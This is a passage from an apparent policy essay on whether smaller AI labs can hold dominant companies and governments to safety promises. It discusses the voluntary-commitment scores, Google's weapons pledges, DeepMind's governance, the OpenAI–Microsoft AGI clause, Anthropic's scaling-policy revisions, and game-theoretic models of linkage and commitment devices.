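Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as both 17 per cent and 22.9 per cent, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do. Wang and colleagues attributed this to market incentives, since capability reports also help to sell the product.

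These scores measure disclosure, and a company may have kept a promise without publishing evidence. Most of the commitments did not require publication, and some security measures work better if outsiders know little about them. The scoring could also be generous. Companies with no audio or image models could earn points on watermarking. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

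Two of the study's researchers separately scored every indicator using the same documents, and at first disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores. Wang and colleagues blamed much of this on the vague wording of the commitments. If specialists who spent months on the question disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, a customer or job applicant is unlikely to recognise a breach with any confidence.

The scores offer slight evidence that reputation matters. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. These six are among the most closely watched developers and may have more to lose from bad publicity. But they also have more staff to write safety reports, and Wang and colleagues suggested that the earliest signatories may already have been doing much of what they promised. The study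 did not examine whether low scorers lost customers or recruits. The companies also made these promises to a government, which has far more power to punish them than a small lab does.

### Employees and recruits as an audience

Researchers may be the most useful audience, because they understand the promises and are expensive to replace. In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that when a candidate joined Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why. He said that after a few candidates had done so, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice.

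If this is right, a company can lose recruits over its conduct and change that conduct in response. But Amodei's company benefits from the idea that its good example improves the industry, and it had loosened its own published scaling policy earlier in the year. His recruits may also have exaggerated how much the practice mattered, since their new employer had asked them to mention it. And when a rival copies an attractive practice, this is better evidence that it competes for staff than that staff would punish it for breaking a promise to another lab.

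Google's promises on weapons are a more direct test because the company reportedly made one to a small lab, agreeing when it bought DeepMind in 2014 not to use the lab's technology for military purposes. In 2018 Google DeepMind and its founders also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. That year Google published principles that ruled out weapons mainly designed to injure people, and it dropped a bid for a $10 billion military contract.

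Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The contract states that the system should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

A research scientist who left Google DeepMind over the contract published an account of his attempts to prevent it. About 250 colleagues signed his petition, and more than 600 employees signed a later letter asking Google to refuse classified work. He asked senior people inside and outside the company to use their influence, and says nearly all declined. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had signed the 2018 pledge and publicly supported Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but he stayed after Google signed the contract. The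 researcher knew of only one other person who had left because of it.

He is also an interested party, since he organised the campaign, lost, and wrote partly to explain why he resigned. He chose not to quote private conversations, so readers cannot check what he says about them, and some colleagues may have objected in ways he never saw. Google did withdraw from a Pentagon drone competition in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources. Even so, there were far more signatures than known departures, which suggests that many employees will object to a broken promise but very few will resign over it.

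The case also shows how easily people can disagree about whether there was a breach. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and still runs it, denied having compromised, saying the world had become more dangerous and Google's underlying principle had always been to weigh benefits against harms. Grossman and Van Huyck's lenders might call this an excusable default, while the former researcher thought Google had abandoned a clear prohibition. Outsiders have little reason to punish Google for breaking a promise to DeepMind when DeepMind's own leader says the principle hasn't changed.

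Finally, a company has more than one audience, and they may want opposite things. In March 2026, people familiar with the negotiations said some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after employees protested. Some feared it would back out again. Google had given way to its employees over weapons and so gained a reputation as an unreliable supplier with a customer more powerful than any lab.

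## Whether linking safety to compute, money or knowledge keeps the stronger party in

A lab that can't count on outsiders to punish a breach can use issue linkage, which makes cooperation on one matter depend on conduct in another. For example, a lab might supply its newest models only while its investor observes the safety limits, or offer a lower price in return for those limits. Linkage can persuade a party to accept a deal it would otherwise refuse, and can give it more to lose by breaking the deal.

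### How linkage makes a deal possible

In *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979), Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett explained how linkage helps parties agree. When an agreement on one issue would mainly benefit one side and cash compensation is impractical, the parties can add another issue that mainly benefits the other side.

Suppose a set of safety limits would make a lab 5 units better off but the stronger party 2 units worse off, so the stronger party refuses. A cheaper licence would make the stronger party 4 units better off but the lab 3 units worse off, so the lab refuses it. If they combine the two, each gains 2 units and both can sign.

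James Sebenius warned in *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983) that adding issues can also destroy an agreement. If the lab insists on a rule about publishing research, and that rule lowers the stronger party's payoff by another 3, the whole package leaves the stronger party worse off by 1 and it rejects the deal.

These sums show only that both sides would sign. In the running example, both sides already prefer the agreement to having none. The difficulty is that the stronger party gains by breaking it later.

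### How linkage makes a breach more expensive

Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston's *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (1990) examines this second use in collusion between companies that compete in several markets. A company that undercuts its rival in one market may face retaliation in all of them. The paper shows that if the companies and markets are identical and costs are constant, this threat doesn't make collusion easier to sustain, because a company that expects retaliation in every market will cheat in all of them at once.

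Linking a safety agreement to a second issue with exactly the same payoffs likewise leaves the stronger party's threshold at 0.75. The stronger party now loses 2 per period after a breach instead of 1, but it can also gain 6 at once instead of 3. The pact between four labs failed for the same reason against a stronger party that cheated all of them together.

Now suppose the second issue is a supply contract. The stronger party gets 5 per period if it keeps the contract, 6 in the period when it breaks it and 1 per period without one. Breaking this contract gains it only 1 and then loses it 4 per period, so its threshold is 0.20. If a breach of either agreement ends both, the stronger party does best to break both at once if it breaches at all. It then gains 4 and loses 5 per period afterward, so its threshold is 4/9, or about 0.44.

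| What a breach ends | Immediate gain | Loss per later period | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety agreement alone | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Safety agreement and an identical one | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Supply contract alone | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Safety agreement and supply contract | 4 | 5 | 0.44 |
| A more fragile agreement alone | 3 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Safety agreement and the fragile one | 6 | 1.33 | 0.82 |

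The supply contract helps because the stronger party would lose more than it gained by breaking it. With a discount factor of 0.6, it would gain 1 now and lose 6 in later periods. The difference of 5 is more than enough to cover the safety agreement's shortfall of 1.5 on its own.

The combined threshold always lies between the two separate ones, so a lab should link safety to something the stronger party is very unlikely to break. In the last two rows, a stronger party with a discount factor of 0.8 would keep a separate safety agreement, but it breaks both agreements if the lab links safety to the fragile one.

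The surplus also disappears as the stronger party finds other suppliers. If that party's payoff without the contract rises from 1 to about 4.67, the contract's own threshold reaches 0.75 and linking safety to the contract no longer helps.

The lab also loses a lot by carrying out the threat. Suppose the contract is worth 6 per period to the lab and its next-best customer would pay 2. The lab then loses 7 per period if it ends both agreements, compared with 3 if it ends only the safety agreement. The stronger party may reasonably doubt that the lab would keep both agreements ended for ever.

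A shorter punishment is easier to believe, and linking the agreements can make it enough to deter a breach. With a discount factor of 0.6, the stronger party loses 4.8 if both agreements are suspended for two periods, more than the 4 it gains from a breach. Without the link, it would lose only 1.5 even if the safety agreement ended permanently.

### Paying for compliance

The lab can also link safety to money. Suppose it pays the stronger party 1 per period, but only after seeing that the stronger party kept the limits. The stronger party now gets 7 from keeping the agreement and still gets 9 from breaking it, because a breach forfeits the payment. Its threshold falls to (9 − 7) / (9 − 5) = 0.50.

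The payment cuts the lab's payoff from 4 to 3 per period and raises its threshold from 0.40 to 0.60, as in the earlier bargaining example. If both parties have the same discount factor, the deal now requires it to be at least 0.60, down from 0.75.

The timing of the payment matters. In the bargaining example, the lab paid without waiting to see what the stronger party did, and the stronger party's threshold fell only to 0.60. If the lab pays afterwards, it can cheat by withholding the money, but it then gains 1 once and loses 2 in every later period, so it will still pay if its discount factor is above one third.

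With a payment of *p*, the stronger party's threshold is (3 − *p*)/4 and the lab's is (2 + *p*)/5.

| Payment per period | Stronger party's threshold | Lab's threshold | Discount factor both need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A payment of about 0.78 makes the agreement easiest to sustain. If the payment is larger, the lab becomes the party more likely to break the agreement. A lab that worries about its next funding round may have a discount factor of only 0.5, and it then can't credibly promise more than 0.5 per period.

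Paying the stronger party to be careful leaves the lab better off than having no agreement, since it gets 3 per period instead of 1, though it may seem unfair that the weaker party pays. The lab must verify compliance before each payment, which is much easier for a limit on public releases than for a limit on internal research.

### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

The stronger party can also pay the weaker one, but it has no reason to keep paying once the weaker party has fallen too far behind to compete. Stafford and Trager proposed that the stronger party share knowledge instead, which keeps the weaker one close enough to remain a threat.

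In a model of two states, the leader starts one or more discoveries ahead. In each period, both sides decide whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both. One discovery will eventually prove transformative, but nobody knows in advance which one. It will permanently benefit the side that makes it first and permanently harm the other.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does research, cooperation ends permanently. The leader gains certainty that it will be first, the laggard gets tested technology without having to develop it, and both face fewer accidents.

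Stafford and Trager illustrate the result with a discount factor of 0.95 and a 40 per cent chance that a period's research produces a discovery. Each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being the transformative one. The payoff is 1 per period for winning and −4 for losing.

| Leader's advantage | Would the laggard stop research? | Would the leader share? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | No | Yes | Race |
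| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes | Agreement |
| 3 or more | Yes | No | Race |

When the laggard is only one discovery behind, it has too good a chance of winning to give up. When it is three behind, the leader would rather keep its discoveries. With the paper's numbers, withholding one discovery raises the leader's payoff by 0.45 in every later period, which is worth 8.55 now, while the additional accidents in a race would reduce its payoff by only about 2.7. Avoiding accidents is therefore not enough reason to share. The leader must also fear losing the race, and that fear fades as its advantage grows.

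The leader can't count on the laggard dropping out, either. With these numbers, even a laggard too far behind to catch up gets an expected benefit of 3.42 from ordinary discoveries in a period of research, at a cost of 1.25 including its own accidents.

Higher stakes can make the bargain easier. If the penalty for losing is 1 per period instead of 4, the leader has less to fear and the two sides reach no agreement, whatever the gap between them. If ordinary discoveries are worth little enough, a large gap is no obstacle, because the laggard drops out or the leader shares to prevent accidents. If they are worth too much, the two sides race at any gap.

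Sharing knowledge doesn't always work better than paying money. Stafford and Trager found cases where only one of the two could sustain an agreement. Sharing knowledge works better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the transformative one is probably far away. They also found that it could sometimes work when one side couldn't observe the other's research at all.

A historical example of issue linkage is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology, but many states without such weapons objected that they would get nothing in return. The final treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries have the capability to build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

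It is hard to say how much of this the technology sharing achieved, since some countries also relied on an ally's nuclear protection. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that civilian assistance makes a state more likely to pursue weapons, but also that the prospect of it persuaded some states to join the treaty. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) objects that AI is very difficult to contain because it is intangible, especially when developers release it openly. If so, a leader may have little exclusive knowledge to offer, and a laggard can cheat more easily.

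The knowledge gap between a small lab and a dominant rival will often be too large for a bargain. The lab has better prospects if it is close behind in one field the rival cares about, since the model concerns knowledge in a particular domain, not the parties' overall size. But even a successful bargain leaves the leader free to pursue the transformative technology. It reduces the danger from two developers racing but does little about a leader that is reckless on its own.

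### The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft is the best-known attempt to link an AI lab's mission to compute and money. In July 2019 OpenAI announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

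Microsoft's rights under its contract with OpenAI stopped at artificial general intelligence (AGI). The 36-page contract became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’* explained that the limit existed because unrestricted access to AGI could concentrate too much power in Microsoft.

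Microsoft then greatly increased its stake, obtaining an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and investing another $10 billion in 2023. GeekWire reported from the trial that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion.

According to press reports that Willison collected, the companies also agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Microsoft's rights would therefore end only when Microsoft and other investors could expect to be paid.

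In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement as OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. An independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft (2025) said its rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". It would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

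OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. In return for this and other concessions, OpenAI gained more freedom to work with other companies, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the new corporation, a stake worth roughly $135 billion.

These terms were soon revised. In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that they had not changed the definition of AGI or the process for determining it. At about the same time, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy large amounts of computing capacity based on Amazon's chips. Microsoft hinted at a dispute over the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). On 27 April the companies announced new terms, at least the third revision since the start of 2025,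 according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026).

| | July 2019 | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | Microsoft is the exclusive cloud provider | OpenAI buys a further $250 billion of Azure services; Microsoft loses its right of first refusal | OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud; they normally appear on Azure first |
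| **Microsoft's rights** | Preferred partner for selling pre-AGI technology | Models and products through 2032, including those after AGI | Non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032 |
| **Money** | Microsoft invests $1 billion | Revenue sharing lasts until the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays a capped revenue share through 2030; Microsoft pays none |
| **Effect of AGI** | Marks the limit of the licence | Ends exclusivity and revenue sharing, and may end research rights early | None announced |

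Microsoft's April 2026 announcement doesn't mention the AGI clause by name. It says OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison, Directions on Microsoft and The Decoder all took to mean the clause was gone. The Information reported that the cap on those payments is $38 billion, but Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*).

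### What the AGI clause gave OpenAI

The clause could have given OpenAI leverage, because Microsoft stood to lose valuable rights if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. But it was a poor way to enforce a safety agreement, because losing those rights depended on OpenAI reaching AGI, regardless of how carefully Microsoft behaved. An enforcement clause would have suspended Microsoft's licence if Microsoft broke a particular safety condition.

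The clause may even have weakened Microsoft's reasons to cooperate by threatening to end part of the relationship. If Microsoft values next year's benefits at 95 per cent of this year's and sees a 10 per cent chance that AGI will end its rights by then, its discount factor for those rights is about 0.86. That chance would presumably rise as the technology improved, so Microsoft would have the least incentive to cooperate when safety mattered most.

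OpenAI could still trade the clause for other terms. It gave up most of the clause's effects in October 2025 and apparently the rest in April 2026, while gaining freedom to choose its cloud providers and a limit on what it owed Microsoft. So many terms changed at once that outsiders can't tell what OpenAI got in return for the clause. Amazon's offer probably strengthened OpenAI's position at least as much as the clause did, since it gave OpenAI another source of money and compute.

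The companies traded mostly commercial terms: licences, exclusivity, revenue and cloud purchases. The original clause had a safety purpose, if preventing one company from controlling very powerful AI counts as safety, but it restricted who could use the technology, not how they could use it. The October 2025 terms contained two provisions that look more like safety limits. One required "appropriate safety guardrails" on models developed after AGI, but the announcement did not define those guardrails. The other limited the computing power of models if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it. That limit could have slowed a dangerous project, but it also protected OpenAI from a competitor.

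The April 2026 announcement mentions neither provision. Both may still be in the contract, but the companies chose to publicise the commercial terms. When one clause serves both safety and profit, a lab that needs money or freedom can trade away the whole clause, including its safety protection.

The clearest promise about safety in October 2025 went to a regulator. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that he had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized", and that he would therefore not oppose OpenAI's restructuring in court. This was also issue linkage, but here the state was the stronger party, because Bonta could withhold something OpenAI badly wanted and ask for safety in return.

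### When the stronger party uses the link

A link can work against the lab because the stronger party can also threaten to cut it. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a country gains power over a trading partner from its ability to interrupt their trade. The partner is more vulnerable when it gains more from the trade and would find it harder to trade with someone else. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's, so an interruption would have hurt Bulgaria far more.

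A link meant to deter the stronger party can also give the lab a reason to tolerate a permanent breach. The linked supply contract from earlier is worth 6 per period to the lab, which would get 2 elsewhere. Suppose the stronger party starts breaking the safety limits in every period but keeps up the contract. Without the link, the lab would end the safety agreement, because it gets 0 by complying alone and 1 with no agreement. With the link, ending the safety agreement also ends the contract, so the lab would get 1 + 2 = 3, compared with 0 + 6 = 6 if it tolerates the breaches.

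A government can apply such pressure through other companies as well, as the Pentagon did when it used its contractors against Anthropic.

Defenders of linkage can reply that the lab's dependence creates this danger, whether or not a contract mentions safety. A company that supplies most of a lab's computing power can always threaten to stop. The remedy is to have alternatives. In the example, the lab refuses to tolerate the breaches if it can get more than 5 elsewhere, because ending both agreements would leave it with more than 6. A lab should therefore try to link safety to things the stronger party needs from it, and buy what it needs from several suppliers.

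OpenAI told investors that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute" and that losing the partnership could harm its business, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*. OpenAI called the warning a standard legal disclosure. By then it was also buying computing power from CoreWeave, Google and Oracle.

Microsoft depends on OpenAI too. It recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion at year end (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). An analysis of Microsoft's filings suggested that around 70 per cent of its AI revenue came from OpenAI (Corden, 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*). Carrying out a threat to end the relationship would therefore be expensive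 for either company.

This mutual dependence helps explain why the companies kept renegotiating instead of separating. It is weaker evidence that linkage protects safety, because the published terms never made Microsoft's access depend on how safely it used OpenAI's technology. Enforcing such a condition would also have required OpenAI to risk much of its financing and compute over a safety violation.

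## Whether boards, contracts and published policies bind a dominant actor

If a lab doubts that an agreement will stay in the stronger party's interest over the long run, it can ask for a commitment device, which makes it impossible or damaging for that party to break its promise. A board with outside members, a contract clause or a published safety policy can be such a device. How firmly it binds depends on who can undo it and what they would lose by doing so.

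In the running example, the stronger party gains 3 by breaking the agreement alone. If it must also pay a penalty *F* for doing so, its threshold falls to

(3 − *F*) / (4 − *F*).

A penalty of 1 lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.67, and a penalty of 3 removes the temptation. But if the stronger party can cancel the whole arrangement at a loss of 0.5, it will do that instead of accepting the penalty of 3, and its threshold falls only to about 0.71. If it can cancel without any loss, the threshold stays at 0.75.

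An advance notice requirement can partly replace a penalty. Suppose the stronger party can cancel without penalty, but must announce it one period ahead. If the lab uses that time to withdraw its own cooperation, the stronger party never gets the payoff of 9. It gets 6 during the notice period and 5 afterwards, so it has no reason to leave. This works only if the stronger party can't secretly break the agreement first, and if the lab still has something to withdraw, which it usually doesn't once it has sold itself.

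### Giving up options

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why a party may gain by limiting its own freedom. A company benefits from its "right" to be sued, because without it nobody would lend the company money or sign a contract with it. Schelling also imagined a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but would have no reason to keep that promise once free. His best hope is to let the kidnapper learn a damaging secret about him, so that going to the police would ruin them both.

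Some commitment devices are permanent. A party can't take back a secret it has revealed, or rebuild a burned bridge in time to retreat across it. The threat of a lawsuit binds a company less tightly, because the company may win the case, settle cheaply or outlast an opponent with less money. Handing a decision to an agent binds a party only until it replaces the agent, and any oversight board whose members the stronger party appoints has this weakness.

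Schelling also suggested that parties with no enforcer divide a large exchange into many small ones, so that each side risks little at any step and can stop if the other cheats. A lab could transfer its technology this way over several years, though a buyer that wants control immediately will probably refuse or pay less.

### Posting a hostage

The economist Oliver Williamson studied a supplier that has to build a specialised plant for a single buyer. If the buyer cancels its order, the supplier is left with a plant worth little to anyone else. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), Williamson argued that the buyer can reassure the supplier by posting a hostage, something the buyer will lose if it cancels. The buyer benefits too, because a supplier that feels safe will offer better terms.

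The best hostage is worth a lot to the party that gives it and little to the party that holds it. In the running example with a discount factor of 0.6, the stronger party keeps the agreement if breaking it would mean losing a hostage it values at 1.5 or more. But the lab could invent a breach and seize the hostage. Keeping the agreement is worth 10 to the lab, and breaking it is worth 7.5 plus the hostage's value to the lab, so the lab has an incentive to break it if that value is more than 2.5.

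A natural hostage in an AI deal is the lab's right to take back its technology if the buyer breaks a safety condition. The buyer would dislike losing the technology, but the lab would be eager to get it back, so both sides would want a neutral judge of whether a breach had happened. The judge must also be able to enforce the decision, but a company that already has copies of a model's weights can keep using them secretly, and a government may refuse to hand anything back.

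### A ruler who gained from being bound

*Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, describes how Parliament and the courts came to bind the English Crown, a borrower much stronger than its lenders. The Stuart kings had forced their subjects to lend to them and often repaid late or not at all. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, and it later lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Parliament represented many of the people who lent to the government, and it had recently helped to remove a king.

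The Crown gained a great deal from these limits. Its debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, as lenders became willing to finance a war with France. North and Weingast also pointed to the fall in interest rates from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to about 3 per cent by the 1730s.

Later historians have questioned how much of this the constitution explains. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that British borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for decades after 1688. David Stasavage argued that lenders were more confident when the Whigs, who had close ties to them, controlled Parliament. If he is right, Parliament protected the lenders, who were the weaker side, mainly while their allies ran it. The same could be true of a company's safety board.

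The English case had two features that most labs lack. A king who tried to undo the settlement risked losing his throne, and he needed new loans every time he went to war. A dominant company will likewise accept a real limit on its power if the limit brings it something it can't get otherwise, but once it has bought the lab, it may already have most of what it wanted.

### DeepMind's attempts to bind Google

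DeepMind tried several ways to bind Google over seven years, which Sebastian Mallaby describes in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), his book about Hassabis and the company. The first two, a ban on military use and an ethics board, came with the 2014 sale. In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine *1843* that a separate agreement gave this board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created.

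Elon Musk attended a DeepMind oversight meeting in August 2015, and four months later he helped launch OpenAI as a competitor to Google. The outsiders who knew enough about AI to oversee DeepMind were also the most likely to have AI plans of their own.

The founders then sought a structure with more legal force. They proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (Google's parent company) and three independents. Neither company could win a vote without at least two of the independents, so the rules for choosing and replacing them would have mattered most. The founders also wanted DeepMind to become a "global interest company", with a duty to the world as well as to its owner. If Google refused, they planned to leave with funding from outside investors.

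DeepMind's founders wanted autonomy from Google and considered a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google rejected the plan, and in April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the negotiations were over, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and how Google applied it.

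Google's position was easy to defend commercially. It had bought DeepMind and was paying for its researchers and computers. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent group wrote off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called Google an "AI-first" company since 2016, so the research was becoming more important to its main products. Under the founders' proposal, Alphabet would have kept paying for DeepMind while six of the nine board members came from outside the company.

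| Device | Who could undo it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on military use (2014) | Google, as owner of the technology | Google agreed to Pentagon use in 2026 |
| Ethics board (2014) | Google and DeepMind, which set it up | It never became an effective independent check |
| Board with three independent members | Neither company alone, if the rules protected the independents | Google refused it |
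| Global interest company | Depends on the final legal terms | Google refused it |
| Leaving with outside money | Google, by refusing to sell | The founders could resign but couldn't take the company with them |

Google accepted the commitment devices that it could easily undo later and refused the ones that would have bound it. The theory predicts this behavior from an owner that already has the asset, but it is only one case, and Google may have had other objections to the details. The founders could in principle have sued over the terms of the sale, but they would have been employees suing their employer over promises about technology that didn't exist yet.

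DeepMind had more leverage before the sale, when Facebook was also interested in buying it. The founders could have insisted on the nine-member board as a condition of selling, or sold a minority stake first. Either choice might have lost them money or the deal, and in 2014 few investors were willing to fund a research lab with almost no revenue.

### Whether a seat at the table is enough

According to Mallaby, Hassabis came to believe that taking part in important decisions matters more than having a formal structure. OpenAI's experience gives this view some support. In November 2023 its nonprofit board, which had full legal authority over the company, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The board's legal authority was not enough to keep him out once the staff and Microsoft,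 which funded their work, opposed the dismissal.

Hassabis's influence also grew after he gave up on independence. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and put him in charge of the combined unit. That gave him far more say over Google's AI than he would have had running a lab outside the company.

But leadership roles are easy to change. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the Gemini models as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. The unit no longer has its own chief executive.

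Hassabis presented the change as his own decision, telling staff that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture and help influence what is to come" (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). He may well have more influence over long-term questions as Alphabet's chief scientist. But he no longer runs the team that builds the models, and any influence he has still depends on Pichai listening to him.

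Replacing people like Hassabis isn't free. Nolan reports that Alphabet's shares fell by about 5 per cent on the news, although Google announced on the same day that Jeff Dean was leaving, and its next flagship model was already months late. If investors value such people that highly, their threat to resign gives them leverage over the company. But they can use it only once, and it protects an agreement only if they are willing to resign over safety.

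Dean and three colleagues left to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. He said a company outside Google could make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply the computing power, so the new lab starts out depending on the company he left. The lab's legal form also offers limited protection. Under Delaware law, which governs many public benefit corporations, only shareholders can sue to enforce the public purpose, and they generally need at least 2 per cent of the shares. A majority of shareholders can vote to drop the purpose.

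### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

A small lab with no contract may have to rely on a dominant developer's published safety policies. These are promises to the public, and the developer can usually change them.

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (Anthropic, 2025) summarises it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each one required, and that Anthropic had committed to pause development if it could not meet those requirements.

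Anthropic dropped the unconditional version of this commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

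The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix contains commitments that apply when Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are taking the same measures. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

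Anthropic also took on new duties to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, have outsiders review some of these reports, and grade itself publicly against a list of safety goals. It described the goals as ambitious but not as "hard commitments". These duties make it easier for others to see what Anthropic is doing, but they don't restrict what it does.

People disagreed about how much had changed. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He accepted that many readers had still thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Ulysses. In the discussion of his piece on the forum LessWrong, a critic replied to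 this kind of argument that moving from an unconditional to a conditional policy was a massive change. The critic argued that if Anthropic had meant its promise to depend on others, it could have written that from the start.

Karnofsky is right about the text, but his argument also shows how weakly the earlier promise bound Anthropic. The company could undo it by publishing a new version, and the main visible consequence was criticism from people who had taken the promise as firm. The critic's complaint suggests that the revision did Anthropic some harm, since a company known for revising its promises will have more trouble convincing people to trust the next one.

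The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July 2026, compared with three in the policy's first 20 months. Some changes were small, such as an April clarification that Anthropic remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, whether or not the policy required it. Any company is free to do this, so the clarification gives other parties nothing more to rely on.

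Other revisions changed when a safeguard applies. In version 3.0, the threshold for automated research was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By version 3.4, the threshold was either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress plausibly due to automation. The baseline for that doubling is now the fastest sustained progress seen without much help from AI. If that pace was higher than the 2018 to 2024 average, the doubling test is harder to meet than the old threshold.

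The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons originally covered models that could "significantly help" capable teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. A model now has to be able to substitute for scarce human experts, which makes the threshold harder to meet, but the damage only has to be comparable to COVID-19, which makes it easier. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons for all of these changes, since precise definitions are easier to test. A party that relies on the policy still has to read every new version, because Anthropic can weaken its promise by revising the policy rather than violating it.

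### Promises that depend on what rivals do

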